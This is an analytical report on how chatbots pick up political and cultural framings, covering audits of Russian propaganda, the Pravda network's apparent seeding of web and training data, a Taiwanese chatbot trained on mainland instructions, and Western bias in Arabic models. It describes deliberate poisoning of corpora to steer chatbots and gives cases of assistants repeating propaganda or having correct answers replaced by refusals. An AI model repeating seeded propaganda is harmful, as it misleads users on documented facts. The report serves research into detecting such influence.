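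The user sees the same sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. A developer can immediately block a website from the search step, but generally has to retrain a model to remove what it learned from that website. The problem also extends beyond Russian products. According to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said in December 2026 that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

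### Seven questions in three languages

In January 2026 Ihor Samokhodskyi published an audit of six chatbots through Policy Genome, a project he founded. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, an assistant from the Russian search company Yandex. He asked each chatbot seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. All seven were about well-documented matters on which Russia has spread a false account, such as whether Ukraine staged the 2022 massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv.

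*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that the four American chatbots answered 86 to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. Alice refused none of the questions in Russian and endorsed the Kremlin's account in 86% of its answers, but it refused 86% of the questions in English. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Alice mostly either refused to answer in Ukrainian or gave pro-Kremlin answers.

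DeepSeek's answers were accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms, such as "coup" for Ukraine's 2014 Maidan revolution and "special military operation" for the invasion. Nilsson-Julien adds that another 14% of the Russian answers were misleading, and describes the English and Ukrainian answers only as mostly fully or partly accurate.

With seven questions per language, 29% is two answers, 14% is one and 86% is six. If DeepSeek's two Kremlin-worded answers had fallen at random among all 21, both would have been in Russian one time in ten (7/21 × 6/20), so the result is weak evidence by itself. Chatbots' answers also vary from one run to the next, and *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) found substantial variation across repeated prompts about the same war. Still, DeepSeek's result is consistent with the prompt-language effect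 that Waight and colleagues measured on far more questions, and the difference between Alice's Russian and English answers is much too large to be chance.

None of this identifies a cause. Samokhodskyi's method page for the audit, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the goal is "not to prove intent or infer causality". His newspaper commentary, *I tested Russia's AI*, is less careful. It calls Alice's answers "an information weapon" and suggests that models trained on Russian-language data absorb state propaganda from it. This may well be true of DeepSeek, but he did not test the claim.

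### An answer that Alice showed and then withdrew

One observation in the audit suggests that a refusal can be imposed after Alice has started to answer. When Samokhodskyi asked it in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it first gave a correct answer, saying that Russian forces were responsible. Seconds later, a refusal replaced the text. He recorded this on video.

The system could therefore produce the correct answer, either from training or from a page it had fetched, and a later step removed it. That step was most likely a separate program that checks the text as it appears on the screen. Cleaning the training corpus would not have prevented the removal.

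Alice's Russian answers are harder to explain. Yandex may have post-trained the model to give them, or the model may have learned them from Russian news. They may also come from Yandex's search results, which are censored. Two months into the invasion, a search for Bucha returned only picturesque views of the suburb, according to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica. Even a model trained on unbiased text would give a distorted answer if it relied on results like those.

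DeepSeek used Kremlin terms only in Russian, which suggests that the terms came from Russian text, since an instruction to favour Russia would presumably have affected its English answers too. That text could have been in the training data or on a web page that the chatbot had just found. Some of DeepSeek's other answers look more like deliberate control. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe, reports that when Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked about Bucha, the model added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

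### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's test

The best-known dispute over these routes concerns a group of Kremlin-linked websites. According to the website Riddle, Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed 193 of them in February 2024. Researchers now call the group the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages.

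The network seems to have very few human readers. According to Re: Russia, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found that the network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 subscribers, and that its websites had no search function and often did not scroll properly. The group concluded that the content was intended for machines. In its own announcement, the group wrote of a "likelihood" that the content was flooding training data.

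In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the pro-Russian Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, as heise online's *Poisoning training data* reports, and debunked them in 48%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the network's deliberate seeding, or "LLM grooming", was working.

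The claim changed as others repeated it. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that phrase under a headline about training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the material entered training data.

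The dates make training an unlikely explanation for much of what NewsGuard saw. Developers need months to train and release a model, so a chatbot that repeated a February 2025 story in tests NewsGuard published that March had almost certainly retrieved it from the web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024. Developers also run their own crawlers, and a model could have learned the older stories from the state media that the network copies, but retrieval fits the evidence much better.

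### Data voids

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation based on data voids, which are topics with few good sources. If someone asks about an obscure laboratory in Armenia and only a Pravda site has written about it, a chatbot that searches the web will find that site, even if nobody planned it.

The researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on April 22, 2025. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They ran every prompt in English from Manchester and Bern, with four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. They labelled the resulting 416 answers by hand.

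Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and four of these used the link to support the false claim. The citations were concentrated in answers to the NewsGuard prompts (14) and the very specific ones (20). Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts, so they favour data voids as the explanation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or labelling rules, and for counting claims as repeated even when a chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

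Their experiment is good evidence about when chatbots cite Pravda sites, but weaker evidence about why chatbots support false claims. Gemini hardly ever cited Pravda, yet it supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which works out at 14 of the 21 cases. Those answers must have another explanation, such as an uncited page, something learned in training or invention. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely because several chatbots made the same error in response to the same prompts. Citations show only what a chatbot fetched, so counting them can't detect a framing that the model absorbed from its training corpus.

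Data voids and deliberate seeding are also compatible explanations, since false text may get through because of a void and someone may have deliberately put it there. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whereas an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure ones. They describe this network fairly, but other operations may work differently.

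### Why later audits report anything from under 10% to 70%

Three more audits followed in 2026, and at first sight their results are impossible to reconcile.

The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organization that the late Yevgeny Prigozhin created. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining and cited the foundation's article.

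In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested language models on topics that mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

By far the largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), appeared in December. It used an automated system to generate questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and put 6,000 questions to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the share was lower for questions drawn from ordinary news.

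| Audit | Questions | Size | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Pravda claims, from widely debunked to obscure | 416 answers | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | 3,000 answers | about 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 answers | about 70% |
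| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Propaganda narratives and ordinary news | nearly 90,000 answers | under 10% |

The studies tested different models and did not all count the same thing, but the choice of questions probably explains most of the spread in their results. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims 70% of the time in a data void and 2% of the time elsewhere (the second number is invented). If 12% of the questions fell into a void, the overall rate would be about 10%. If all of them did, it would be 70%. The high figure describes how chatbots behave when good sources are missing, and the low one is closer to what a typical user would see.

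The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about five topics related to the war, in five languages. The chatbots cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones, according to The Insider. Questions about conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO led to these citations far more often than questions about refugees or war crimes.

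These audits all tested finished products. They help estimate how often users encounter Kremlin claims, but a low rate could mean that the corpus contained little propaganda, that the search step ranked it low, or that post-training taught the model to rebut it.

### From leaked plans to training corpora

There is now much stronger evidence that some people deliberately write for chatbots. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes the agency's plans for news outlets, fake think tanks and Wikipedia-style reference sites in several languages, with influencing chatbots as one stated aim. The agency also planned an encyclopedia about Armenia with misleading entries on local politicians.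 At least three such sites existed before their hosting company blocked them.

The Armenian plan looks like an attempt to fill a data void, since much less text exists about Armenian politicians than about American ones. It weakens the argument that Russian operations don't target data voids, although it comes from a different operation than the Pravda network. Still, the documents are evidence only of intent. A contractor has an incentive to exaggerate its influence to its client, and a site that went offline early may have had no influence.

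Evidence about training has to come from corpora and models. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It expects that these pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers, but the count alone doesn't justify that confidence. Even if all the pages were in a single monthly crawl of about two billion, they would make up 0.002% of it, and developers deduplicate and filter the archive before using it. However, the overall share can mislead, as it did for Chinese state media, because the pages may make up much more of the text on a narrow topic.

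DFRLab tested whether the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorized such text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages, so the researchers used older propaganda. They gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023.

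The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had captured nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model therefore does not necessarily memorize a text that is in the archive. The RT result concerns a single article, which other sites may also have copied. As with the Chinese party slogans, a model can recite a text without adopting its claims.

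Searching a corpus for unwanted sites can also turn up legitimate ones. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 supposed Pravda domains and counted almost two million matches for 2024. But his counts begin in 2013, years before NewsGuard's dates for the network, and two thirds of the matches he analysed are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Both languages have well-known newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, including the independent *Ukrainska Pravda*, so the list probably caught ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. A developer who used such a list to clean a Ukrainian corpus could remove good Ukrainian reporting on the war.

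Even an accurate list of the Pravda network's domains would miss much of the material, because the network keeps adding domains and the original stories remain on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents that links to the network have also spread to Wikipedia and to the notes X users attach to posts.

### Tests that would tell the routes apart

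The simplest way to test where a framing comes from is to ask the same questions with search on and then off. If the framing disappears without search, it came from retrieved pages, and if it remains, the model learned it or the developer imposed it.

*What does AI think about Ukraine?*, a Ukrainian study by Texty.org.ua and OpenBabylon, comes close to the second half of this test. The team asked 27 downloadable models 2,803 questions in English, outside any chatbot product. For each question, the model had to choose among four answers the team had written to represent a pro-Ukrainian view, "Western neutrality", Russian propaganda and ignorance. Models from Chinese companies chose the propaganda answer 19.7% of the time, more often than models from other countries. Across all the models, the propaganda answer was most common on history questions, at 26.9%.

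A model that picked at random would choose each answer 25% of the time, so these figures are less alarming than they look. The labels are also debatable. One answer labeled as propaganda is that Ukrainian identity has deep historical ties to Russia that complicate the formation of a separate identity, and a historian with no sympathy for the Kremlin could defend part of that claim. The agreement between models is more telling, because at least 25 of the 27 chose the propaganda answer on each of 28 questions, which random choice could not plausibly produce.

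Most of those models had been through post-training, so the study can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of what developers added later. A researcher could separate them by giving a base model the start of a neutral Russian sentence about February 2022 and comparing the probabilities of "special military operation" and "invasion", then repeating the test in English and with the finished assistant. DeepSeek has published base models, so this is feasible for the case in the Policy Genome audit. If the base model gave the Kremlin's term a much higher probability in Russian only, the corpus would be the likely source. If only the assistant showed this pattern, the likely source would be post-training.

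If the corpus is open, researchers can also search it for the wording and see which sites supplied it. As Reliable Russian News shows, a match does not prove that the model learned from that text, but finding no match is good evidence that the model did not learn the wording from the corpus, provided the search covers copies and paraphrases.

Dates can also help show whether a model learned a story in training. If it repeats details of a story that first appeared after its training data ends, it must have fetched them or received them from the user. To test for learning, researchers could compare base models from the same developer trained before and after the Pravda network's rapid growth in late 2024. A general rise in Kremlin claims might have many causes, but a rise limited to stories the network had published, with no change for similar stories it had not published, would be much harder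 to explain without the network.

### The complaint about Western framings

Russian scholars Baysha and Trofimov (2026) make the opposite accusation in *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* ("On the ideological biases of generative AI"). They used discourse analysis to examine an analytical report that ChatGPT wrote about the conflict since the Maidan protests of 2013–2014. They concluded that the report gave a black-and-white account, left out important nuances and reproduced a negative image of Russia that was standard in Western politics long before chatbots existed. They attribute this to Western media texts in the training data.

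They propose that models absorb Western framing from English text, much as Ukrainian researchers suspect that models absorb Russian framing from Russian text, and this is plausible. English dominates most corpora, and a model trained mainly on English-language news should learn the terms and assumptions of that news, including those its readers no longer notice. It would be inconsistent to accept this explanation for "special military operation" in Russian answers but dismiss it for Western terms in English ones.

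The evidence is thin, however. Baysha and Trofimov analysed one text from one chatbot and didn't compare languages or models, so they can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training or retrieval. A description of Russia may also be negative because of what Russia did. Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, and stating this fact does not amount to adopting a framing, whichever country's newspapers reported it. The complaint has more force when it concerns whether to call the events of 2014 a revolution, a coup or an overthrow of the government, which is a question of framing.

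Samokhodskyi criticizes the same American chatbots for being too even-handed. He found what he calls "bothsidesism" in 5 to 19% of their answers, such as the reply that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". Texty.org.ua and OpenBabylon also count "Western neutrality" as a bias, and found it more often than any other. Baysha and Trofimov might see an answer that mentioned both NATO's expansion and Russia's responsibility for the invasion as an improvement, while Samokhodskyi might see it as a concession to propaganda. Audits can determine whether a chatbot is correct about Bucha, but on other questions their percentages depend on whose description of the war the auditors use as the standard.

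## A Taiwanese chatbot trained on mainland Chinese data

Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a chatbot named CKIP-Llama-2-7b online on October 6, 2023, and withdrew it on October 9. The academy's CKIP Lab, a group founded in 1986 that makes dictionaries, corpora and software for Chinese, had built it. Outsiders usually have to guess what text a commercial chatbot learned from, but the institute responsible for this one named most of the data its researchers had added, which makes the failure easier to trace.

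According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023), the chatbot named Xi Jinping as the national leader, October 1 as National Day and "The March of the Volunteers" as the anthem. These answers are correct for the People's Republic of China, but Taiwan's president was then Tsai Ing-wen, its national day is October 10, and its anthem is "The Three Principles of the People". When asked about the constitution, the chatbot reportedly referred to the People's Republic's constitution (Ting and Chung, *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, 2023). It also gave its own nationality as Chinese.

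Accounts of the project describe a researcher in a hurry, and there is no sign that anyone in China planted the answers. Fan Yun, a lawmaker from Taiwan's ruling party, however, called the episode "an issue of cognitive warfare".

### From Llama 2 to CKIP-Llama-2-7b

The lab started from the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and aimed to make it better at traditional Chinese. Ting and Chung report that most of the added text came from the traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project (COIG). COIG is a mainland collection of instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable answers for use in post-training.

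Global Voices names a second instruction set, dolly-15K, and describes both it and COIG as mainland datasets. But employees of the American software company Databricks wrote the original dolly-15K in English, so the lab presumably used a Chinese translation. A translated American set is less likely than COIG to be the source of mainland answers about a national day.

Both sets were in simplified characters, the mainland script. James Liao, the president of Academia Sinica, said that the researcher had only converted them to traditional characters.

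### What character conversion leaves unchanged

The People's Republic began simplifying characters in 1956 and has changed about 2,000 of them. A basic converter replaces each simplified character with its traditional form. It doesn't change the writer's choice of words, which often differs between the mainland and Taiwan.

The table gives five pairs of mainland and Taiwanese terms. The mainland terms appear either in *Atom-7B*, Llama中文社区's description of a mainland model, or in a report by the *Global Times* (2023), a Chinese state newspaper. The Taiwanese terms appear either in the Chinese abstract of Jao's thesis, *The development of the 'Taiwanese ChatGPT'* (2024), or in a newsletter from the magazine 台灣光華雜誌 (2026).

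| Meaning | Mainland term | After conversion | Usual Taiwanese term |
|---|---|---|---|
| data | 数据 | 數據 | 資料 |
| quality | 质量 | 質量 | 品質 |
| network, online | 网络 | 網絡 | 網路 |
| artificial intelligence | 人工智能 | 人工智能 | 人工智慧 |
| blog | 博客 | 博客 | 部落格 |

The last two mainland terms contain no simplified characters, so conversion leaves them unchanged. The result for "quality" is worse, because 質量 usually means mass in Taiwan, in the physics sense. Some converters also replace whole words from a list, which would fix most of this table, but they still can't identify the speaker.

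Suppose a mainland dataset contains the instruction 我国的国庆节是哪一天 ("On what day is our country's national day?"), in simplified characters, with the answer "October 1". The converter turns the question into 我國的國慶節是哪一天. Every character is now right for Taiwan, but the answer is wrong, because "our country" means the writer's country, which the mainland author never named. A model trained on the converted pair learns to answer this question in Taiwan's script with "October 1". Global Voices reports an exchange of this kind, in which someone asked the chatbot "Who is our country's leader?" and it named Xi.

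Conversion also removes the script as a clue to what a phrase means. Suppose a hundred passages contain the phrase "our country", 90 by mainland authors in simplified characters and 10 by Taiwanese authors in traditional ones. Before conversion, a model can learn from the script that the phrase always means Taiwan in traditional text. After conversion, all hundred passages are in traditional characters, and the phrase means Taiwan in only 10 of them. Leaving the mainland text in simplified characters would at least have let the model learn the difference, but it would not have been safe either, since Waight and colleagues found that state news in simplified characters affected answers in traditional Chinese.

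The Taiwanese text in the training mix probably did little to correct this. Wikipedia articles refer to countries by name and seldom use the phrase "our country". Taiwanese thesis abstracts use it to mean Taiwan, but rarely mention Taiwan's leader or anthem.

### The instruction data or the base model

Academia Sinica blamed the converted datasets, as a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) recounts. Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at the academy, instead blamed Chinese web content that the chatbot had absorbed through Llama 2, according to a Taipei Times news report.

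Lee's explanation is possible. Meta reported that Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's pretraining data, but that is about 2.6 billion of its two trillion tokens. Most were presumably from the mainland. A model could easily learn who leads "the country" from that much text.

However, at least one answer can't have come from Llama 2's pretraining data, which ends in September 2022. When asked who had made it, the chatbot replied that Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had developed it jointly, and that its birthday was February 7, 2023. The *Global Times* quotes the full reply from Taiwan's Central News Agency. The chatbot could have made up a date, but such a specific false identity looks copied from dialogues written for another chatbot, which would mean that text was added after Meta's pretraining.

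Other models built on Llama 2 also count against Lee's explanation. *Taiwan LLM* (2023) describes a version given further pretraining and post-training on Taiwanese material. It averaged 54% on the paper's tests of traditional Chinese, against 34% for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. It took "NTU" to mean National Taiwan University, while ChatGPT gave the address of a university in Singapore. It recognized "22K" as slang for a graduate's low starting salary, while ChatGPT suggested the purity of gold. The paper's examples are favourable and none is about politics, but they show that a model built on Llama 2 can acquire Taiwanese defaults. Lee also worked on TAIDE, the government's language model, whose first versions used Llama 2. If the Chinese text in Llama 2's training data were enough to cause the problem, TAIDE should have had it too, unless its Taiwanese training text outweighed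 that Chinese text.

A third candidate is Atom-7B, on which the chatbot was partly based, according to Radio Free Asia. A mainland developer community made Atom-7B by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 on large Chinese corpora, including web pages, news, Chinese Wikipedia and 200 gigabytes from WuDao. If the report is right, the chatbot's base model may have been trained on much more Chinese text than the small amount Meta used.

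Researchers could test the three explanations by post-training two versions each of Llama 2 and Atom-7B, one on the converted instructions and one on a set of similar size by Taiwanese authors. They would then ask all four models the questions about "our country" many times. If mainland answers appeared only with the converted instructions, on both base models, the institute's explanation would be right. If they appeared with both instruction sets on Llama 2, Lee would be right. If they appeared with both sets only on Atom-7B, the cause would be the mainland developers' continued pretraining. A simpler first step is to search the instruction sets for National Day, the anthem and Fudan. On the present evidence, the converted data is the most likely cause, but Atom-7B is a serious possibility.

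### The institute's defence

The researcher in charge said that questions about the anthem, National Day and the constitution were not anticipated in the model's design, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations". Academia Sinica added that the model was the work of individual researchers, not an official product, and was not intended to be a Taiwanese ChatGPT. The model could generate analyses of people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties.

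The lab did have a historical project, which *Capture the Ancients from Codices* (Ma, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes. The project extracted the careers of officials from Qing records, although the model adapted for it was a version of Bloom, not Llama 2. But the institute had also advertised much broader uses, including question answering, and people will ask such a system about their country. The *Taipei Times* commentary lists this use along with customer service, copywriting and teaching Chinese. A report of October 6, reposted by the university NKUST, presented the model as a new option for commercial users.

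"Hallucination" also describes these answers poorly. A model that invents facts should make scattered errors, but these answers agreed with one another and were true of a real country. The defence explains why nobody had checked the answers, but not where they came from. The narrower purpose would not have avoided the problem either, because mainland and Taiwanese historians disagree about Taiwan's place in the Qing empire.

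### Why Taiwanese developers borrow mainland text

The project reportedly cost NT$300,000 (roughly US$9,000), too little to pay many people to write instructions. Lee told the *Taipei Times* that Taiwanese social media produces plenty of text, but that much of it on the forums PTT and Dcard is gibberish, short-lived slang and quarrels. Chang Kai-hsin, who teaches law at Tunghai University, cited copyright as another obstacle, especially for projects with government funding.

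Eric Huang, the chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, said Taiwanese researchers try to keep Chinese influence out by converting simplified characters to traditional ones or by excluding material from China altogether. He warned that exclusion may leave a model with too little data, making it less versatile and more likely to invent things. The CKIP case suggests that converting characters does almost nothing to keep the influence out, which leaves developers with exclusion and the resulting shortage of text.

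### TAIDE and its sources

TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, is the best-known attempt at the second way. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council launched it in April 2023, half a year before the CKIP chatbot failed. Its team negotiated with government bodies and private publishers for the right to use their text. Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026) lists the Central News Agency, the Public Television Service, ministries, legislative databases, online dictionaries and the magazine itself among the sources. Chang Chau-lyan, director of the computing centre involved, says in the article that 90% of the Chinese text in mainstream international models comes from China. The article calls data collection the project's biggest obstacle.

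Choosing sources this way works like an allowlist of publishers' domains, so it doesn't require recognizing mainland framings in the text. But it also narrows the range of voices. A model trained on text from ministries and public broadcasters will pick up official Taiwanese wording more readily than everyday speech or sharp criticism of the government.

In May 2025 AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* reported that work on TAIDE seemed to have stalled or been "suspended", and that its developers had not answered questions. One source was Wesley Kuo, whose company Ubitus had supported a rival Taiwanese model, TAME. Any suspension was temporary, because TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* lists new models in August 2025 and February 2026, both built on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The February model, the newest on TAIDE's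 Hugging Face page, was given extra training on Taiwanese text, partly to make its wording sound less like a translation. The team was therefore still correcting the model's Chinese almost three years into the project. Gemma was also trained on Chinese text that TAIDE's licences don't cover.

TAIDE has users, but it is hard to say how many. The organizations that Jao interviewed in 2024 were considering it but had not formally adopted it. The download count in PDIS's *Taiwan's version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* is weak evidence of use. Thian's *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* (2026) describes an elementary school that tried out a TAIDE chatbot for learning Taiwanese and English. The school's first difficulties were awkward logins and reluctant teachers, not the model's language.

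Other projects are now addressing the shortage of text. The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a public training corpus in December 2025, and 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026) reports that it grew from 0.6 to 6.5 billion tokens within a year. About 3.5 billion of those tokens came from the environment ministry's research on subjects such as water quality and climate. Such reports can teach a model to write 資料 for "data", but they probably contain little about how people in Taiwan talk or argue about politics. The whole corpus is only 1.3% of the 500 billion tokens that AmCham Taiwan says were used to train TAME. Jing (2026), in *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million to build Taiwan's open source AI*, reports that a privately funded foundation will spend that sum over three years.

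### Testing for mainland terms

TAME beat GPT-4o across 39 evaluations and passed Taiwan's university entrance and bar examinations. A model can pass these examinations and still write 質量 for "quality", because the examinations test knowledge rather than word choice.

*Characterizing Bias* (2025) has a more suitable design. It collected 110 items that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, described each one to a range of models, and asked for its name. Most of the models leaned towards the mainland names. The paper also counted the names in existing corpora and found the Taiwanese ones more common in every traditional Chinese corpus, which suggests that text originally written in traditional characters carries the local vocabulary. Text converted from simplified characters would lack that vocabulary, so a developer could use the same count to check a supposedly Taiwanese corpus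 for converted text, treating a high share of mainland names as a warning sign.

The count needs a human baseline because mainland and Taiwanese vocabularies are mixing. *台灣發展本土AI築數位防線 日本攜輝達建產業專屬模型* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that presents TAIDE as a defence against mainland influence, uses the mainland term 數據 for "data". A test that treated every such word as contamination would penalize a model for writing as some Taiwanese journalists do.

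Vocabulary was also only part of the problem in 2023. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) covers political manipulation along with scams, medical misinformation and discrimination, but it tests whether a model recognizes harmful content. The CKIP chatbot's exchanges about National Day involved no harmful request and no conspicuous mainland term. Catching that failure requires asking a model about "our country", "the president" or "the capital" without naming Taiwan, and checking which country its answer is about.

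## Western associations in Arabic-language models

The Western associations in Arabic-language models concern everyday things such as dishes, first names and towns, and they appear even in models trained only on Arabic text. They have no single source, and no government coordinated the text behind them. The Taiwanese chatbot's mainland answers, by contrast, probably came from one collection of mainland instructions.

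*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAMeL, a test for Western associations in Arabic-language models. The title refers to models that continued an Arabic sentence about Islamic prayer with an alcoholic drink. The researchers took 628 sentences from posts on X and left a blank where the writer had named a person, a dish, a drink or the like. Only an Arab name or term fits the context in 250 of the sentences, while either an Arab or a Western one fits in the other 378. They also compiled more than 20,000 Arab and Western names and terms to put in the blanks.

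### One sentence and its score

One of the 250 sentences reads, in translation, "What the world spoils my Arab cooking skills will fix, today I made ___". The researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to Arab and Western dishes in the blank. With N Arab and M Western dishes, the bias score is

score = 100 · (number of pairs with P(Western dish) > P(Arab dish)) / (N · M)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 4% to makloube, 2% to molokhia and 0.5% to freekeh, and 3% to pizza, 1% to lasagna and 0.2% to ravioli (invented figures). Pizza is more likely than molokhia and freekeh, and lasagna is more likely than freekeh, so the Western dish is more likely in three of the nine pairs and the score is 33%. An ideal model would score close to 0% on this sentence.

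The 2023 models averaged between 40% and 65% on the 250 sentences. Models trained only on Arabic mostly did better than multilingual ones, but the problem remained. Adding a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered most models' scores, while adding only a label for Arab culture had little effect.

Most of the models seem to have been indifferent to the words "my Arab cooking", though Naous and colleagues describe the results as a preference for Western entities. A model that ignored those words and treated all dishes alike would score 50%. Common words also get a high probability in almost any sentence, regardless of culture. Lee, Xu and colleagues corrected for this in *CoCoA* (2026) by subtracting the log-probability a word has with no sentence before it. After this correction, mentioning Arab culture barely changed the scores of four newer open models, which were 36 to 43% on the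 Arab sentences and 38 to 43% on the neutral ones.

To see whether the training text was responsible, Naous and colleagues applied the same test to six Arabic corpora, building for each a simple model that only counts four-word sequences. The Arabic Wikipedia model had the highest bias score, followed by the models for international news and web pages. The models for local news and tweets had the lowest scores. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and machine translations from English may explain part of the result for web pages. Developers usually treat Wikipedia as high-quality text, so choosing a corpus for quality can make this problem worse.

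### Smaller gaps in English

If Western content in the corpus were the whole explanation, models should handle Arab culture worse in English than in Arabic. Naous and Xu tested this with CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 entities and 367 contexts, each in both Arabic and English. The contexts are the 250 Arab sentences from CAMeL and 117 longer passages that refer to the entity less directly.

When the models filled in blanks, their bias scores were lower in English than in Arabic in nearly every case, reaching 15 to 30% for names and places. The models still had difficulty with food and drink in both languages. Naous and Xu also inserted Arab and Western entities into the same passages and asked models to pick them out. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3.3 70B identified them correctly.

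| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic (%) | Western, in Arabic (%) | Arab, in English (%) | Western, in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The pattern has exceptions. In Arabic, Llama recognized Arab drinks and authors slightly better than Western ones, and it did almost equally well on both for food. But for places, the gap was 15 points in Arabic and about one in English. For XLM-R, an older and smaller model, the gap for places was 27 points in Arabic and six in English.

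Picking out a town's name in a passage tests reading, so a model could fail without having any Western outlook. This is why Naous and Xu call the bias "perceived". The failure still matters, because a model that mistakes a town's name for an adjective can't connect the town with anything it has learned about it.

### Why common Arabic words cause trouble

Naous and Xu examined four possible causes, starting with how often an entity appears in the training data. That data is undisclosed, so they instead counted occurrences of each Arab entity in mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Accuracy improved with frequency up to a point. The models did poorly on some entities with fewer than ten occurrences and best on those with between 1,000 and 100,000. Above a million, accuracy fell, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

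Many of these very frequent entities are also ordinary Arabic words. Makloube, a dish of rice and meat, is also the word for "flipped", and one place name is also the word for "proposed". When such a word appears in a corpus, it mostly has its ordinary sense. Naous and Xu checked a dictionary for other meanings of the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country. Even models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on names with another meaning, while most models came close to 90% on the rest. Llama's accuracy was between 40 and 60% for countries where many place names are ordinary words. It was highest for the Comoros, where the names come from the Comorian language and have no other meaning in Arabic.

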